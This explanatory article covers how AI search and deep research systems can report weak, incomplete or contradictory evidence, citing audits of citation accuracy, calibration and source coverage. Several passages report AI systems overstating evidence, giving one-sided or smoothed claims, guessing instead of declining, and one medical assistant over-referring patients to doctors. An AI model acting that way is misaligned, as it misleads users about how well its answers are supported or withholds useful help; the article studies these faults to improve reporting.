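# How AI systems can tell users about the limits of their results

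## What a limitation statement has to tell the user

Many AI systems now search before answering a question. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents from the web or a private collection, writes an answer from them and cites them so that readers can look up the source of a point. A deep research agent is a more elaborate version that searches in many steps, uses earlier results to guide later searches and produces a long cited report, often within minutes.

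An AI system's answer can mislead even when every sentence has a source. The documents behind it may be poor, or they may disagree and the answer may reflect only one side. The system may also have missed important documents in its search, or found them but failed to open them. A limitation statement is a sentence or short passage in which the system tells the user what is weak, missing or disputed in the answer. The system can report only the problems it has detected, and problems can arise at every stage between the question and the finished text.

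### How a cited answer comes about

The system's main steps are to write a search query, retrieve documents, select some to read, write the answer and attach citations. Deep research agents repeat these steps several times. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop of planning, executing and synthesising, and points out that an early mistake shapes everything the agent searches for and writes afterwards.

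Agents often repeat a query, or barely change it, after it has returned nothing useful, according to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026). An agent can also search competently among the wrong set of candidates, which *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) lists as a separate fault from a bad query. In both cases, the user sees only the results and not the search the agent should have run.

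Many retrieval systems convert the query and each document into lists of numbers, and return the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. Rasheed and colleagues explain why this closeness cannot distinguish agreement from disagreement. A paper that finds a treatment effective and a paper that finds it useless mention the same treatment and the same symptom, so both are returned as good matches, and a later step has to read them to tell which is which. Retrieval can also miss documents for simpler reasons, such as a paywall or a dead link.

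A search agent chooses which documents to open and when to stop. Finding one supporting document early can lead it to write similar queries, open more supporting documents and stop before it meets any counterevidence. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Search Shapes Conclusions*. They gave two models questions from a benchmark of medical systematic reviews (studies that gather and weigh the research on one question). For each question, they fixed the set of available documents and changed only the order, putting supporting documents first in one condition and opposing documents first in another. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average direction of the documents the models read differed by about 0.24 between the two orders. Two runs of the same agent would differ somewhat anyway, so the ordering probably does not account for all of that difference.

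An AI system can find good sources and still summarize them badly. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested search agents on health questions for which expert reviewers had already written a conclusion. They read 20 of the agents' logs. In 18, the agent made synthesis errors, such as overstating evidence that was "very uncertain" or giving effect sizes that appeared in none of its sources. In 6, it made errors in retrieving or choosing sources. Twenty logs is a small sample, but an audit of consumer products also suggests this problem, since 56.3% of Google AI Overview's answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the expert review, although the product had access to that review. Newer models do better, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 0.411 out of 1 for accuracy and completeness combined when the published review was blocked.

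Errors can also enter at the last step, citation. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and Wang (2026) traced each error in the reports of AI-Q, a multi-agent deep research system, to the agent that introduced it. The orchestrator, which coordinates the other agents, introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations (invented content), and the rest were citation mistakes. A claim with a missing or wrong citation may well be true, but the user can't check it.

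A review at the end catches only some of this. Rasheed and colleagues observe that the reviewing agent often works from the same evidence as the writing agent, so it can confirm that the text is consistent with that evidence and still miss that the evidence is lopsided. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) instead recommends explicit monitoring in the middle of the process. For limitation statements, this means the system should log which documents failed to open and which results it skipped, because otherwise it can't report them when it writes.

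### An invented example

In this invented example, a user asks whether a sleep supplement helps people fall asleep faster. The system finds 40 relevant documents but can open only 30 of them. Twelve of those support the claim that it does, 6 contradict it and 12 point neither way.

A careless system would answer:

> Yes. Research shows that this supplement helps people fall asleep faster, and multiple studies confirm the effect.

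With 12 supporting documents to choose from, the system could follow the claim with three sound citations. A checker that compared each citation with its sentence would find nothing wrong. But the user would not learn that 6 of the 18 documents that take a side are against the claim, or that the system left a quarter of the search results unread.

Those ten unread documents could reverse the balance of evidence. If all of them contradicted the claim, the count would be 16 against and 12 in favour. If all of them supported it, the count would be 22 in favour and 6 against. Neither extreme is likely, but nothing the system has read rules either out. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues report an interval instead of a single estimate when part of the evidence is out of reach. The 40 documents are also only the ones the search found, so the counts leave out any relevant documents it missed.

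### Weak, incomplete or contradictory

A phrase like "the evidence is limited" can describe three different limits, which is partly why people often confuse them. Each can occur without the others, as three made-up cases show.

Evidence can be weak even when the system has read all of it. Suppose someone asks about a drug for a rare disease, and only two studies exist, with a dozen patients each. The system reads both, and both report a benefit, but two dozen patients are a weak basis for a conclusion.

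Source coverage is how much of the relevant material the system searched, opened and used. It can be incomplete even when everything the system read is excellent. For example, suppose a homeowner asks whether a small garden shed needs a permit. Under the national rules, which are clear, official and consistent, it does not. But the town has its own rules that could reverse the answer, and the page they are on does not load.

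Strong sources can also contradict each other, even when the system has read all of them. For example, one large, careful trial of a treatment might find fewer heart attacks among the treated patients, while another finds more. There may be an explanation, such as a difference in the patients, but a plain yes or no would hide the conflict.

A system can score well on one of these limits while another goes unnoticed. Rasheed and colleagues propose separate measures for the share of claims that a reader can trace to a source, the share of citations that support their claim, and the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports. Separating them is sensible, but all three are calculated from sources that the system retrieved, so the town's page that failed to load would not lower any of them. Detecting that gap requires something like the candidate pool that Xiao and colleagues use,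 which is a set of relevant documents chosen in advance and used to judge the search.

The invented supplement case has both incomplete coverage and contradiction. The document counts aren't enough to tell whether its evidence is also weak, because a large trial and a short web article each count as one document. Twelve of the documents neither support nor contradict the effect. A system that goes by topic could easily cite them as support, because they mention both the supplement and sleep.

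### What disclaimers and confidence scores leave out

The most familiar warning on AI products is the blanket disclaimer, which is the same for every answer. One example in Microsoft's collection of design examples is the line "Generated content may be inaccurate or false", displayed by the chat service Hugging Chat. The line is true and may be worth reading once for a new user. Google PAIR's *Set the right expectations* advises designers to make an AI system's limitations clear, above all where the stakes are high. But a warning that accompanies every answer cannot help anyone tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one, and in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) participants generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer condition they saw. Microsoft's collection also includes cues tied to a particular output, such as highlighting on the words to which the model gave a low probability.

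Making every answer vaguer is no better. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and treats deliberately noncommittal answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec (2025), ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, so an unnecessary caveat makes a right answer worse. Its list of causes of uncertainty includes missing knowledge, outdated information and unclear requests, but has no separate entry for sources that contradict each other or documents that would not open. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and the *Model Release Notes* for August 2026 announce a new section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

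A confidence score cannot substitute for a limitation statement, even though it varies from answer to answer, because it does not measure the strength of the evidence. Confidence is the system's estimate of the probability that a claim is correct. It is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims the system rates at 80% turn out to be correct. The strength of the evidence is how much the studies or documents can establish. A system can be almost certain of a claim about weak evidence, such as "the evidence on this supplement is mixed." It can also have low confidence in its reading of an excellent trial because the scanned table is hard to make out.

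How a confidence score was produced also matters. Developers can ask the model to rate its own answer, or have it answer several times and count how often the answers agree. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that repeated answers can confidently reproduce a shared error. Rewording the request for a confidence score, without changing its meaning, also shifted the score enough to change decisions that depended on a threshold. The paper recommends using confidence to trigger outside checking, not as evidence that a claim is true. That seems right, particularly for answers with sources, because ten answers drawn from the same one-sided documents will tend to agree without adding any evidence.

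Users also have trouble working out what the number refers to. The interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) mostly preferred percentages to labels such as "high" or "low", but within a single interview several of them switched between conflicting ideas of what AI confidence means. Many also argued that confidence information was not enough by itself. In the invented supplement answer, "85% confident" could be read as the share of studies in favour, the share of people whom the supplement helps, or the chance that the sentence is true. Under any of these readings, the user would still not know about the ten unread documents.

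### The limit, its consequence and the next step

A useful statement names the limit, explains how it affects the conclusion, and tells the user what they can do about it. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that an assistant should communicate uncertainty whenever this would, or should, influence the user's behaviour, with more care where a wrong answer could do more harm. The explanation and the advice are needed because a limit stated alone rarely influences what the user does. A user who reads only "Ten documents could not be opened" could reasonably take it for a technical hiccup and skip it.

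Working out the consequence of a limit also helps to decide whether it belongs in the answer. In the invented supplement case, the ten unread documents could reverse the count of 12 to 6, so the user needs to know about them. If only one document had failed to open, it could not have reversed the count, and the system could probably just record it in a log. It might still deserve a mention if it were the one large trial on the question.

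An example in the Model Spec shows why a limitation statement should include a next step for the user. A user uploads a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. In the recommended reply, the assistant explains that it cannot read the label and asks for the name of the medication. Guessing that the pill looks like ibuprofen counts as a violation. So does flatly declining to answer, which is honest but doesn't tell the user how to get an answer.

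For the ten unread documents in the invented case, the three parts fit into a few lines:

> I could not open ten of the 40 documents I found, and they could change the answer. Of the 30 I read, 12 support the effect, 6 contradict it and 12 do neither. If you have library access, I suggest checking the ten I could not open before you rely on the supplement.

The advice has to fit the limit. Library access might settle the invented supplement question, but it wouldn't help the patient with the rare disease, because the system has already read the only two studies that exist.

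## Checking how well each claim is supported

To warn users about weak claims, a system first has to identify them. The usual method is to split the answer into claims, find the passage each one cites, and decide whether the passage supports it. The system then has to judge the quality of the source, since a claim can cite a poor study accurately.

### From sentences to claims

A claim is one checkable statement, and a sentence often contains several. The careless answer in the invented supplement case included the sentence "Research shows that this supplement helps people fall asleep faster, and multiple studies confirm the effect." One trial could support the first claim but not the second, so no single label would fit the whole sentence.

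*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) split reports into sentences with ordinary parsing software. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. Many readers would do the same, but some of those sentences may have nothing to do with the source. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to split reports into statements and set aside those that did not help to answer the question, such as "That's a great question!" *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) extracted only the conclusions. A system that checks its own answers should check both the small facts and the conclusions, because a conclusion can be stronger than the facts support even when every fact is sound.

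### Finding the passage

The checker next needs the text of the source, preferably all of it. Search tools often return only a short snippet from each page, which may leave out the sentence that limits the finding. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 95 of the 496 documents it cited on one benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458.

A citation should also lead to a specific passage. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. Ren divided its 87 guideline documents into 63,650 passages and gave each one a header with the source, page and an identifier. A nurse can then go straight to the cited page instead of searching the whole document.

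DeepTRACE compares two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation grid marks which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the support grid marks which sources actually support it. Two measures follow:

- Citation accuracy = cells marked in both grids ÷ cells marked in the citation grid
- Citation thoroughness = cells marked in both grids ÷ cells marked in the support grid

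In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support grid has ten marked cells, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

The grids also help the system decide how to repair a claim. If the cited source does not support the claim but another one does, the system can correct the citation without troubling the user. If none of the sources supports it, the system has to search again, remove the claim or tell the user it found no support.

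### Supported, unsupported or contradicted

A claim is supported if the passage backs it, contradicted if the passage conflicts with it, and unsupported if the passage does neither. Many audits merge the last two. Onweller and colleagues, for example, give a citation a score of zero whether the source contradicts the claim, does not mention it or leaves the matter uncertain. This scoring is enough to rank models, but a system writing a limitation statement needs the distinction, because an unsupported claim may well be true, while a contradicted one is probably a misreading unless other sources back it.

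Ren counted contradictions and unsupported additions separately. In one test, several models received highly relevant guideline passages for 2,989 questions, so that any error came from the writing, not the search. With the original instructions, the model chosen for the assistant contradicted its passages in 51 answers and added unsupported clinical claims in 28. Ren then rewrote the instructions because the model too often told the nurse to send the patient to a doctor. On a separate set of Kenyan cases, such replies fell from 32.7% to 3.2%. On the 2,989 questions, contradictions fell slightly, to 44, but unsupported additions almost doubled, to 55. The combined error rate hides most of this change because it rose only from 2.6% to 3.3%.

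Language models usually assign these labels, and they make mistakes. In a sample of 100 checks, DeepTRACE's automatic judgements of support correlated at 0.62 with human ones, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. Ren first used a specialised detector, but only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct. It often flagged refusals and answers that were merely incomplete, so Ren had a second model re-read every flagged answer.

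A strict checker can also go wrong by comparing an answer with too little text. To estimate what the detector had missed, Ren had the second model judge samples of 50 answers that had passed. For one large model, the estimated error rate rose from 0.97% to 96%. Its answers were long and contained sound medical advice that was not in the three passages supplied, and the second model counted all of it as unsupported. Ren therefore does not rely on the higher estimate. A checker should search all the documents the system has opened before it labels a claim unsupported, and even then the claim may be true.

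### How strong the source is

Suppose one of the 12 supporting documents in the invented supplement case is a trial with 20 people, half of whom took the supplement. On average, those 10 fell asleep 8 minutes faster than the others. If the answer reports this result and cites the trial, the citation is correct and the claim is supported.

The result is still weak. If the time people take to fall asleep has a standard deviation of about 15 minutes, the 95% confidence interval for a trial of this size runs from about 6 minutes slower to 22 minutes faster. The trial is therefore compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or slight harm. With 2,000 people and the same average difference, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 9 minutes faster.

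A large study can be poor too. If the participants knew who was taking the supplement and estimated their own sleep times, their expectations could produce the difference. Adding more people would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. For each important claim, a system should therefore record how many people the study included, what it compared and how it measured the outcome. It should also check whether several documents describe the same study, because three articles about one small trial provide no more evidence than the trial itself. The system needs these facts before it can choose words to describe how certain the evidence is.

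Citation checks do not cover the strength of the cited evidence. None of DeepTRACE's eight measures covers the size or design of a cited study, and neither do the three that Onweller and colleagues use. A system could get full marks on all of them with an answer based entirely on trials of 20 people.

### A record of each check

Rasheed and colleagues call for claim-level auditability, which means that a reader can trace every key claim to the specific evidence for it. They argue that AI systems can now produce reports so easily that checking has become the bottleneck. Ordinary logs may list every query and retrieved document, but they usually don't record which passage supports which claim. Their proposed standard also includes audit effort, the work a reader has to do to check a report.

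The record for three claims in the invented supplement case could look like this:

| Claim | Cited passage | Label | Strength of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one trial, people who took the supplement fell asleep 8 minutes faster | Gives this average difference | Supported | Weak: 20 people |
| The supplement works from the first night | Reports no difference in the first week | Contradicted | Weak: 20 people |
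| The supplement has no side effects | Does not mention side effects | Unsupported | Does not apply |

The system should make these entries while it writes. Rasheed and colleagues recommend continuous checking because it is hard to reconstruct afterwards which passage led to which sentence. Published research systems rarely come with such detailed records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 systems that carry out scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

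### What DeepTRACE found

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public configurations of AI search engines and deep research agents, and reported the results as of August 27, 2025. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135 of the questions. The other 168 were debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

Three of the eight measures concern the answer: whether it is one-sided, whether it is overconfident, and what share of its statements are relevant to the question. Three concern the sources: how many sources the answer never cites, how many statements no source supports, and how many sources the answer needs. The last two are citation accuracy and thoroughness. An answer to a debate question counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement on each side. It counts as overconfident if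 it is one-sided and written in the most confident tone.

| System (August 2025) | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 63.1% |

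The one-sidedness figures are striking because an answer needed only one sentence for the other side to pass. Some of the questions invite a one-sided answer, but the users who ask them may be the ones who most need to hear the opposing evidence. The agents did better on tone, and fewer than 20% of their answers to debate questions were overconfident.

The shares of unsupported statements need more caution. They cover only relevant statements, and by the paper's averages, Gemini had about 3 of these per answer and GPT-5 Deep Research about 124. About 15% of the links would not open, and the audit left those sources out, so it presumably counted a statement as unsupported if its only support was behind a paywall. The results for Perplexity Deep Research are also hard to reconcile, because the audit found that 58% of its citations were accurate but almost none of its relevant statements had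 support. Both can be true only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements the audit considered irrelevant.

### What newer audits show

The links that AI systems cite have improved. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test in which eight AI search tools had to identify news articles from excerpts. They answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and Grok 3's answers to its 200 queries included 154 citations that led to error pages. In 2026, Onweller and colleagues tested 14 newer models on research questions. For every frontier model, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the citations led to a page on the right topic.

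However, many of those pages did not support the claim. Among the frontier models, the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A user who clicks on a citation and sees a page about the right subject could easily assume the claim is sound.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mix up facts when combining too many passages. Hirsch and colleagues saw a related pattern in three open-source research systems. The system with a smaller model invented content at every stage, while the main problem in the two with stronger models was wrong or missing citations in the final report.

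The most recent of these audits, by Singha Roy and colleagues, checks for "smoothed" claims, which have some supporting evidence but are stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. For example, "this supplement helps people fall asleep faster" would be a smoothed account of the invented 20-person trial. For each conclusion in a report, one agent collects supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then scores the claim from 1 (not smoothed) to 5, and a score of 3 or more means the claim is materially misleading.

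On the largest of the four question sets, 27% of the claims from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 29% from GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. The true shares may be lower, because a human annotator who scored a sample of claims gave 3 or more to only 62% of those that the judge had scored that high.

Smoothing can be partly corrected. Singha Roy and colleagues gave two of the models the full text of the documents the models had cited and told them to match each claim to its evidence. The share of materially misleading claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions had a much smaller effect.

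These audits use different questions and definitions of support, so their figures do not form a trend. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other evaluations that show how much results depend on the method. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% in one, while the best system in the other reached only 65% for citation quality. Fabricated links seem to have become a smaller problem, and the harder task now seems to be spotting real, relevant sources that do not fully support the claim.

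### How a system can know that it does not know

Checking claims takes time and can start only after there is an answer to check, so an earlier or easier sign that an answer is likely to fail would be useful. The tools in the 2025 news test rarely gave one. Columbia Journalism Review found that ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signalled a lack of confidence in only 15 responses and never declined to answer.

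A system can look for such a sign in retrieval scores, the agreement among repeated answers, or the confidence the model states when asked. Retrieval scores measure how closely each document matches the query, and they are available before the model writes anything. Agreement is 90% if nine of ten answers say that the supplement works. Agreement and stated confidence both have the weaknesses described earlier.

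Ren tested whether retrieval scores could act as a gate for the Zanzibar assistant, so that when scores were low, it would ignore the retrieved passages and answer from the model's own knowledge. This works only if relevant passages score higher than irrelevant ones. The standard measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant passage scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, a usable gate needs about 0.80.

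None of the retrieval signals Ren tested reached that level. The similarity score had an AUC of 0.72, and a rule based on how far the best passage stood out from the others reached only 0.57. Predicting whether the retrieved set contained anything relevant, which is the closest of these tests to predicting whether the question is answerable, also had an AUC no higher than 0.72.

With a cutoff of 0.50, the gate kept 90% of the passages that fully answered a question, but 74% of all the passages it kept did not. Raising the cutoff to 0.60 reduced that share to 59%, but the gate then rejected about three-quarters of the passages that fully answered a question.

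One pair of questions shows why similarity is a poor guide. Both described the same pregnant patient, but one used "severe nausea" and the other used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum". The first question retrieved a section on treatment, and the answer named specific drugs. The second retrieved a definition of the condition and a study exercise, and the answer said only that "an antiemetic will be given". A definition closely matches a question that uses the term, even though it contains nothing about treatment.

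Ren concludes that a usable signal would have to come from the model that writes the answer, for example from its confidence or from agreement between repeated answers. The study tested neither, so its negative result applies only to retrieval scores. The result also comes from one prototype that nurses have not yet used in the field. For now, a safer design is to have a model read the retrieved passages and decide whether they contain the answer. This is slower than comparing scores, but it might catch the passage that gives a definition without a treatment.

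### Calibration in numbers

If a system states its confidence, developers can check that figure against how often its claims are correct. Suppose a system makes 100 claims at 90% confidence and 72 are correct. A well-calibrated system would get about 90 right, so this one is overconfident by 18 percentage points.

A developer needs to check many claims at each confidence level to distinguish poor calibration from bad luck. If a well-calibrated system made 100 claims at 90% confidence, it would almost never get as few as 72 right. But if it made only ten, it would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance.

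Developers often summarise several confidence levels by averaging the gaps, weighting each by its number of claims. Suppose the same system also makes 300 claims at 60% confidence and 162 of them (54%) are correct. The gap there is 6 points, so the weighted average is (100 × 18 + 300 × 6) ÷ 400 = 9 points. That average looks tolerable even though the gap is 18 points for the claims that users are most likely to trust.

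Good calibration does not guarantee a useful score either. If the system gave every claim 72% confidence and 72% of them were correct, its calibration would be perfect. But users could not use the score to decide which claims to check, because right and wrong claims would have the same one. Developers should therefore also measure how well the score separates right claims from wrong ones, which they can do with the same AUC that Ren used for passages.

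### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, measures whether models admit when they do not know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) released a revised version in October, removing some questions and adding new ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once without tools.

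Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining, counting only the questions it does not answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November, both at maximum effort.

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. In the original paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions (81% of the remaining 61%). Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions. These figures come from the earlier set of questions and are not directly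 comparable with those for the newest models.

The rate also doesn't penalize excessive caution. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless, so accuracy has to appear beside it. And because the models have no tools, the rate is weak evidence about answers based on search results. A model that readily declines questions it can't answer from memory might still write a confident answer from irrelevant documents. A developer could test for this by giving the system questions that its documents cannot answer and counting how often it answers anyway.

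## Measuring and reporting source coverage

The checks described so far apply only to documents the system has opened, so they cannot show whether that selection was lopsided. Detecting this requires comparing what the system read with what it could have read. Developers can make this comparison exactly in a controlled test. Nobody has a full list of the relevant documents on the open web, so there a system can only estimate what it missed and describe its search to the user.

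### How early findings steer a search

An agent that finds supporting documents first may then find more of them, partly because it picks up their wording. If the first page about a supplement promises "deeper, more restful sleep", the agent may put those words in its next query, and pages that contain them are often favourable too.

Xiao and colleagues observed searches diverge in this way in Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent. They ran it in 108 pairs, giving both runs in each pair the same question, documents and first query. The search tool favoured supporting documents in one run and opposing documents in the other. By the fourth search, the agent had written different queries in 64% of the pairs and chosen a different sequence of documents in 75%. The search tool could have caused the difference in documents directly, but it could influence the queries only through what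 the agent had read, because the researchers reused the model's earlier response whenever its input was identical.

Early findings can also lead an agent to stop too soon, but this effect is harder to measure reliably. In a separate experiment with 4,800 runs on medical questions, agents that could decide when to stop did so after an average of about five of ten possible rounds. Xiao and colleagues repeated each condition three times to check how consistent the effects were. For a given question, the effect of the agent's choice of documents on the balance of evidence was moderately repeatable, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.68, where 1 would be perfectly repeatable. The correlation was only about 0.10 for the effect of the decision to stop, so a developer can't tell from a single run whether stopping early biased the answer.

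### Estimating what the whole pool supports

Developers can compare what the agent read against a candidate pool. Xiao and colleagues give every document in the pool a score between −1 and 1, with opposite signs for opposite findings. They want to estimate the average score over the whole pool. Averaging only the documents the agent opened, which they call the Opened Mean, gives a biased estimate if the agent was more likely to open documents on one side.

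Their method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), starts with a model that predicts each document's score from information available before the search. It averages these predictions over the whole pool, then adjusts the result using the documents the agent opened:

Corrected estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × the sum, over opened documents, of (actual score − predicted score) ÷ (N × p × s)

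N is the number of documents in the pool and K is the maximum number of rounds. For each opened document, p is the probability that the agent would choose it in that round, and s is the probability that the search would reach that round. Dividing by p gives less weight to documents the agent was more likely to choose, and dividing by s gives more weight to documents from late rounds, which many searches would not reach.

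For example, an agent always opens two documents from a pool of 50 that all have a predicted score of 0. The first document supports the claim, so its score is 1. The ranking gave it a 10% chance of selection, five times the 2% it would have had in a random draw, so it contributes 1 ÷ (50 × 0.10) = 0.2. The second contradicts the claim, so its score is −1. It had a 2% chance of selection, so it contributes −1 ÷ (50 × 0.02) = −1. The Opened Mean is 0, but the corrected estimate is (0.2 − 1) ÷ 2 = −0.4.

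Xiao and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average, even if the predictions are poor, as long as the probabilities are correct and every document has some chance of selection. For a single short search, the estimate can be far off because one document that was unlikely to be selected can change it a lot. CESS therefore pulls the estimate part of the way back towards the average prediction. Pulling it back by half would turn −0.4 into −0.2.

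The researchers tested the method on 200 questions from MS2, the benchmark of medical systematic reviews, and on 36 debate claims with Open Deep Research. The agent had opened four documents in the MS2 test and two in the debate test. The error in the table is the average distance from the true pool average.

| Test and measure | Opened Mean | Predictions alone | CESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS2: error | 0.174 | 0.257 | 0.158 |
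| MS2: change when the document order is reversed | 0.245 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Open Deep Research: error | 0.573 | 0.240 | 0.229 |
| Open Deep Research: change when the document order is reversed | 0.585 | 0 | 0.075 |

Compared with the Opened Mean, CESS reduced the error on MS2 by 9.2% and the sensitivity to document order by 39.4%. Across the 216 runs of Open Deep Research, it reduced the error by 60.1% and the sensitivity to document order by 87.2%.

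Most of the improvement in the second test seems to come from the predictions. They use nothing the agent read, yet their error was almost as low as that of CESS. The corrected estimate still put the pool in the wrong category (positive, neutral or negative) in 31% of runs, compared with 49% for the Opened Mean. In a longer test of up to ten rounds, CESS had a higher error (0.310) than a simpler method (0.243) that pulled the Opened Mean towards the typical pool average of other questions.

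A bigger obstacle to using CESS in a live product is that it needs a known pool and a record of the selection probabilities. Xiao and colleagues had to replace the agent's search tool with their own to get both. A commercial search engine does not provide these probabilities, and a page it never indexed has no chance of being selected. CESS is therefore mainly useful for auditing an agent on a fixed collection.

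Developers can also run a simpler test by asking the same question twice and reversing the document order the second time. If the conclusion changes, it depends on how the search ranked the documents. CESS cannot replace this test because it is designed to give the same estimate under both orders, which hides the effect of the ranking on what the agent reads.

On the open web, two separate searches can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose one search finds 20 relevant documents and another, using a different index, finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The first search found two-thirds of the second's results, which suggests that its 20 documents are about two-thirds of all the relevant ones, or 30 in total. Together the searches found 25, so about five are missing. This estimate is probably too low, since search engines tend to return the same popular pages and miss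 the same obscure ones.

### When some documents will not open

If a system knows that documents exist but cannot open them, it can still calculate how much they could matter. Let ρ be the share of the pool that it cannot reach. The average over the full pool is then a weighted sum:

Full average = (1 − ρ) × average of the reachable documents + ρ × average of the unreachable documents

The second average is unknown, but it must lie between −1 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the bound that Xiao and colleagues use:

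(1 − ρ) × reachable average − ρ ≤ full average ≤ (1 − ρ) × reachable average + ρ

In the invented supplement case, a document scores 1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. Of the 30 readable documents, 12 support the claim and 6 contradict it, so their average score is (12 − 6) ÷ 30 = 0.2. The other 10 of the 40 documents are unreachable, so the unreachable share, ρ, is 0.25. The readable documents contribute 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 to the full average, and the unreachable ones can add or subtract up to 0.25. The full average therefore lies between −0.10 and 0.40. Because this range includes zero, the 40 documents could support or contradict the claim on balance.

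By the same formula, the readable documents would need an average above 1/3 to settle the direction when a quarter of the pool is unreachable. Opening more documents could also settle it. If the system opened five of the ten and all five were neutral, the lower end of the range would rise to (6 − 5) ÷ 40 = 0.025, so the balance would be positive even if the last five all contradicted the claim. A system can use this calculation to decide whether trying the closed documents again is worth the time.

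Unlike a confidence interval, the range has no probability attached. Every value in it is possible, though the extremes may be very unlikely. A narrower range requires an assumption about the missing documents. The most tempting assumption, that they resemble the readable ones, is often doubtful. Paywalls are common on journal articles and rare on shops' websites, so the missing documents may well be better studies than the readable ones.

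The range can also be too wide to help. In one of Xiao and colleagues' simulations, the search could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average, and the ranges covered about 96% of the scale. With ranges that wide, it is unsurprising that they contained the true average in all 16,000 cases. They still prevent the system from presenting a few documents as the state of the evidence.

Even a narrow range covers only the known pool of documents, and it counts each document equally. Xiao and colleagues note that developers could instead set weights in advance for quality or duplication.

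### What systems leave out

Deep research agents rarely make their coverage clear. *DEER* (Han, Kim et al., 2026) tested five such systems on 50 expert-level report tasks, using 101 criteria drawn from professional reporting standards. The systems did particularly badly on the criteria for scope, which cover whether a report states what it includes and excludes, its assumptions and its limitations. The reports also looked considerably more professional than they were, scoring between 7.0 and 7.5 out of 10 for format and style but between 4.2 and 4.8 for how well they fulfilled the request, the wider category that contains scope.

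All three models that Han and colleagues tested both with and without web search scored lower in this category when they could search, perhaps because the extra material made the question less clear. An AI judge gave the scores, and its overall ratings agreed fairly well with those of human experts. The models date from 2025, so newer systems may do better.

*DEER* measures whether a report describes its limits. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight models to find out how often a search misses the decisive evidence. An annotator identified the earliest mistake that led to the wrong answer in each run and assigned it to one of six categories.

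| Category | What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | The agent compared possible answers badly or dropped the right one | 27.2% |
| Search coverage gap | The agent never looked for or opened the decisive evidence | 22.8% |
| Constraint neglect | The agent accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 19.1% |
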